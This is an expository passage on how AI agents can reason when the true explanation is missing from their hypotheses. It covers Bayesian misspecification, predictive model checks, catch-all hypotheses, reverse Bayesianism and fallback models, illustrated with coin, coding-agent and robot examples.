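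In the grid world and the household tasks, *EvoBelief* uses ordinary code to enforce the rules it has learned, instead of relying on the model to follow notes. The model proposes actions without seeing the rules, and the code calculates what they imply and overrides the model when necessary. This works well when actions and their effects have a precise format, but the researchers had to write a separate interface for each test environment to turn observations into possible rules. Many beliefs about a software project or a customer would be hard to express this way.

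A text document can hold almost any belief, but the model has to read the document, understand it and act on it, and reading uses up context. One scaffold that Chen and colleagues developed copied all its notes into the context at every step. When they replaced its model with the wordier GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort, the scaffold ran out of context and returned nothing on 99 of 372 AppWorld tasks. Its success rate was 52%, compared with 69% for the scaffold developed without the belief document.

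A coding agent could combine the two methods. It could keep a written note explaining a library change and use a short script to reject any call to the old interface. The script would catch the mistake even if the model had stopped reading the note.

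## What if the true explanation is not one the agent has considered?

The methods described so far help an agent choose among the explanations it has thought of, and they can all fail if it hasn't thought of the true one. Suppose the coding agent considers a typo, a flaky test and a new interface, but the call failed because of a firewall. Statisticians call a hypothesis space misspecified when no hypothesis in it is true. An agent with a misspecified hypothesis space can become certain of a false explanation even if it updates perfectly on the evidence.

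### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 45% of the time, and an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. The agent starts with equal credence in each. Heads is three times as probable under the 60% hypothesis as under the other, and tails is half as probable. After 100 tosses with 45 heads, the odds in favour of 60% are

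$$3^{45} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{55} \approx 80{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The exact figure depends heavily on luck (40 heads would give only about 11 to 1), but the odds keep growing as the tosses continue. They favor the 60% hypothesis because its relative entropy from the truth is 0.046 nats per toss, compared with 0.159 for the 20% hypothesis. The log-odds rise by the difference, 0.113, on average with each toss. The hypothesis with the lower relative entropy isn't always the numerically closer one. If the coin landed heads 39% of the time, 20% would be numerically closer, but the agent would still end up believing 60%.

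The winning hypothesis can also be the less useful one. Suppose the agent can bet a dollar on each toss at even odds. It will bet on heads, expecting to gain 20 cents a toss, but will lose 10 cents a toss on average. An agent that believed the 20% hypothesis would bet on tails and gain 10 cents a toss on average.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general result of this kind. Under certain conditions, a misspecified agent's credence ends up within a limited set of hypotheses, which depends on the model, the prior and the true source of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to much larger hypothesis spaces, where credence gathers near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. After $n$ observations, the credence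 in a hypothesis $h$ is roughly proportional to

$$P(h)\, e^{-n\,(d(h) - d^*)},$$

where $d(h)$ is the relative entropy per observation between the truth and $h$, and $d^*$ is the smallest value that any hypothesis in the space achieves.

When Berk's set contains more than one hypothesis, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, a lead of 32 for heads is quite ordinary, and it gives odds of over 400,000 to 1 in favour of 60%. Tails will eventually take a similar lead and make the agent just as sure of 40%, and the agent will keep switching between the two for as long as the tosses continue.

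### Why a check reveals what the posterior hides

A posterior only compares the hypotheses with one another. If they all predict badly, whatever they have in common cancels out when the agent rescales its credences to add up to 1. A predictive check instead compares the leading hypothesis with the data:

| Tosses | Heads | Odds for 60% over 20% | Chance of so few heads if 60% is true |
|---|---|---|---|
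| 20 | 9 | 10 to 1 | 13% |
| 100 | 45 | 80,000 to 1 | 1 in 600 |
| 200 | 90 | 7 billion to 1 | 1 in 77,000 |

As the agent sees more tosses, it becomes more confident that the chance of heads is 60%, even though the same tosses provide growing evidence that 60% is wrong. A calibration record would show the same fault, since the agent keeps forecasting heads with 60% confidence and is right only 45% of the time.

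A check can miss faults it wasn't designed to find. Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails, but the agent assumes the tosses are independent and allows only for bias. The agent will correctly conclude that half the tosses are heads, so counting heads won't reveal the false assumption. Counting how often the result changes from one toss to the next would reveal it, because 100 independent fair tosses give about 50 changes, and this coin gives 99.

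### Adding "something else" to the list

An obvious remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true. Suppose the agent gives it a credence of 1% and divides the rest equally between the 20% and 60% hypotheses. To condition on the tosses, the agent has to decide how probable they are if the catch-all is true.

| What the agent takes "something else" to mean | Credence in it after 45 heads in 100 tosses |
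|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 54% |
| Every bias from 0 to 100% is equally probable | 19% |
| The coin lands heads 90% of the time | almost 0% |

Each of these is really a definite hypothesis. A true catch-all would also include alternating coins, dishonest tossers and unformulated theories, and nobody knows how to average their predictions. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that this is more than a technical detail. Citing Branden Fitelson and Neil Thomason, they point out that even if someone could calculate the catch-all's likelihood, including it would generally change the other credences substantially. An agent that came to believe the catch-all also still wouldn't know what to expect from the next toss.

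The agent can use the idea as an alarm by choosing a simple rival in advance, such as a fair coin, and tracking the likelihood ratio between it and the leading hypothesis without believing either. After the 100 tosses, the ratio is 58 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. If the 60% hypothesis were true, the chance of the ratio ever getting that high would be at most 1 in 58. Listing the possibility that the true explanation is missing may also help, since Zhang and Li's agents relied on their old answers much less when the options included "the provided data are insufficient".

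### Checking the model from outside

The statistician George Box separated estimation, which takes a model for granted, from criticism, which asks whether the data look like something the model would produce. Gelman and Shalizi build on his work. They compare a Bayesian program to an employee whose employer can't fully supervise it. The program is certain that some hypothesis in its space is exactly true, while the statistician who wrote it knows that all of them are probably false. The statistician therefore has to check the program's work by a method the program doesn't use:

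1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the simulated datasets with the real one, in a graph or by a statistic chosen to reveal a particular error.

In a study of American elections, Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others but income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit. When they let the effect of income vary between states, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

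Some Bayesians think such checks have no place in their theory. According to Gelman and Shalizi, Mark Schervish argued in 1995 that someone whose hypothesis space contains every distribution they are willing to entertain can't reject that space without giving up probability models altogether. If they are willing to entertain others, he argued, they should add them and condition on the larger space. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody could list all the distributions they would entertain. Others accept the need for checks but dispute Gelman and Shalizi's philosophy. The psychologist Kruschke replied that predictive checks can and should be Bayesian. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agree that statistical inference shouldn't rest on the posterior alone but disagree with them about Bayesian confirmation theory.

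The Bayesian side has some merit. Improbability alone can't be a reason to reject a hypothesis, because any exact sequence of 100 tosses is extremely improbable under both of the agent's hypotheses. The agent has to decide which feature of the data to check, and it usually does so with an alternative in mind, though that alternative can be very rough. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by the early twentieth century, physicists could tell that Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. An agent can likewise stop relying on a forecast before it knows what is wrong.

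Once a check has failed, Gelman and Shalizi recommend expanding the model so that it includes the old hypotheses as special cases. If the agent replaces its two hypotheses with every possible bias, the same 100 tosses yield an estimate of 45%, give or take about 5 points. The agent can't expand the model indefinitely, because even very flexible models rest on assumptions, such as independence, and a model that included every possibility would be unusable. The agent also needs new data to test any hypothesis it invented to fit the old data. For example, the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly the observed sequence fits that sequence perfectly but doesn't predict the next toss.

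### What happens to the old credences?

Suppose the coding agent has 60% credence in a typo and 40% in a flaky test, and then thinks of the firewall. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases called reverse Bayesianism. The agent should keep the ratios between its old credences, here 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the firewall should get, but if the agent gives it 25%, the typo gets 45% and the flaky test 30%.

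Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected that thinking of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, going into their best friend's house, and suspects an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. That should lower the ratio of the probability of an affair to that of an innocent friendship.

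A defender of the rule could reply that the person should treat the party as a separate hypothesis and keep the same ratio between the probability of an affair and the probability of a friendship with some other reason for the visit. But then the rule's results depend on how the agent describes its old hypotheses.

The firewall raises a similar problem. Suppose the agent suspected a flaky test only because calls had failed at random before. If a firewall that blocks some calls would also explain those failures, the flaky test should lose credence relative to the typo. The agent can check this by going back to its records and assessing how well each hypothesis, including the firewall, explains the earlier failures. It should keep the old ratio of credences between the flaky test and the typo only if the firewall hypothesis gives it no reason to reinterpret the evidence for them.

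### Preparing for the impossible

Conditioning can't raise a credence of zero, so an agent needs another rule if it sees something that all its hypotheses rule out. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) use a conditional probability system, which specifies credences for every set of models that might remain after the evidence rules out the others, including sets to which the agent currently gives zero credence. These credences must agree with ordinary conditioning wherever it is possible.

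In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He is certain that people will hunt the snakes and the cobra population will fall. Instead, people breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the population grows. His model can't explain this, so he switches to one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

The governor recovers only because Halpern and colleagues gave him the correct model as a fallback. They interpret the fallback credences as an outside analyst's description of how he would react, not as something he has in mind. A designer could give an AI agent such fallbacks, but someone would first have to think of them.

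An agent can also avoid the observation that would trigger the fallback. Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn because it believes the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as the tribe expects, and nobody tests the belief because skipping the ritual looks disastrous.

Another problem is that random outcomes may never rule out a wrong model. Suppose two buttons each work half the time, and an agent considers only two models. In one, the right button works 75% of the time and the left 50%; in the other, the rates are reversed. While the agent presses the right button, that button's 50% success rate gradually convinces it that the left one is better. It switches, and the new results convince it of the opposite. Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent like this keeps switching forever, even though it never sees anything it considers impossible.

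The agent therefore needs to do more than wait for an event it considers impossible. If it always presses the button it thinks is better, it expects to succeed at least 62.5% of the time, so counting its successes would show that something is wrong.

Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects it is missing something. The agent estimates how likely each action is to produce a result it can't explain, and how valuable such a discovery would be. This could give the tribe a reason to skip the ritual once. But both estimates are guesses, and a possible discovery affects the agent's choice only when the familiar options are poor enough by comparison.

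### Anomalies, excuses and missing theories

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a framework they don't question and set aside anomalies, the results that don't fit it, as puzzles for later. If enough serious anomalies accumulate, the field enters a crisis, and scientists may adopt a new framework. Gelman and Shalizi see a parallel in Bayesian practice, where statisticians take the model for granted when they condition on data and look for anomalies when they check the model. They add that historians have found Kuhn's sharp breaks hard to confirm, and that small revolutions happen all the time. For example, a statistician may rethink a consulting problem several times in a couple of hours.

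An agent that followed Kuhn would keep a list of results it couldn't explain and watch whether they were piling up around one assumption. Kuhn gives no threshold for a crisis, but the philosopher Henry Kyburg came closer to one. He proposed that people should give up a framework principle when keeping it forces them to accept too many improbable things. Someone who believes that all crows are black can dismiss one report of a blue crow as a mistake. As the reports multiply, keeping that belief means concluding that people are surprisingly bad at recognising crows or the colour blue, which is a reason to trust their other reports less too. Eventually, keeping the principle does more damage to the person's other beliefs than giving it up would.

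The coding agent could apply this by counting its excuses. Suppose its tests fail at random 5% of the time, and it has blamed random failure for 9 of the last 40 runs. The chance of 9 or more random failures in 40 runs is about 1 in 8,000. Each excuse was reasonable on its own, but together they are hard to believe. Kyburg added that there should also be some alternative that makes the results less surprising. Sometimes the observations really are at fault. A stick looks bent in water, but people who stopped believing it was still straight would have to give up too much else that they know about sticks.

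Kuhn's and Kyburg's warnings depend on something going wrong, but in 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a worry that applies even to a theory with no anomalies. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. If he is right, being the best theory considered so far is weak evidence that a theory is true, because there may be a better one that nobody has thought of.

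An agent could use its own record to estimate how likely it is to have missed the true explanation. Suppose that in 30 of its last 200 bugs, the real cause wasn't on its first list of explanations. It should then begin a similar investigation with about 15% credence that the cause is missing from its list. Suppose also that 40% of the missing causes produced intermittent failures, compared with 10% of the listed ones. Seeing an intermittent failure would then raise that credence from 15% to about 41%. The record therefore provides a prior and a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis that the cause is something not on the list, but only for problems that resemble the earlier ones.

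### Can the agent represent the answer?

Bayesians and their critics agree that no rule for weighing hypotheses can supply one the agent hasn't considered. It has to come from somewhere else, such as a search, an experiment or a suggestion from a colleague. How hard it is to find depends on why the agent missed it. A language model's training data may mention firewalls thousands of times, yet the model may not list a firewall as a possible cause. Asking it for ten more explanations might then be enough. The problem is harder if the agent has no way to represent the true explanation.

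Conditioning can't solve this harder problem because, as Wu points out, it works only on possibilities someone has already specified. If the governor's model has no variable for breeding snakes, no number of cobra counts will lead him to ask about it. Wu accepts that a larger system can learn new concepts and that some Bayesian frameworks allow new hypotheses. But in those systems, a mechanism other than conditioning adds the new concepts or hypotheses.

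Wu also describes a learner who predicts recovery from the colour of a capsule. If colour and ingredient have always gone together, the learner's correct predictions can't show which of the two it has learned about. Testing it on a capsule with the same colour but a different ingredient would. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent has the right concept therefore has to test it on cases like this.

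Categories that suit an agent's situation can stop suiting it. *Epistemic Memory* (Ho, Peng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about whether the agent's categories are still justified from uncertainty about the state of the world and uncertainty about a prediction. For example, a robot might sort objects by colour in daylight but have to rely at night on a depth sensor, which detects only shape. The paper proves that no fixed set of categories can exactly match what an agent can distinguish under two such different conditions.

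Suppose the robot's credences about an object are as follows:

| | Ball | Box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| Blue | 2% | 8% | 10% |

If the agent stored the whole table, it can work out at night that the object has an 83% probability of being a ball. If it stored only the totals for colour and assumes that each colour is divided evenly between the shapes, it will estimate 50%, however sure it was about the colour. Ho and colleagues therefore want agents to keep a record of the possibilities within each category. This helps an agent that compresses its memory, but it doesn't supply a missing hypothesis, because all four possibilities were in the table from the start.

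Keeping detail can still help with hypotheses the agent hasn't thought of. Wu proves that if two histories leave an agent in exactly the same state but require different answers, no procedure using only that state can get both right. An agent that records each failed call only as "failed" can't later tell a refused connection from a wrong argument. If it keeps the error messages, it can reread them when someone mentions a firewall.
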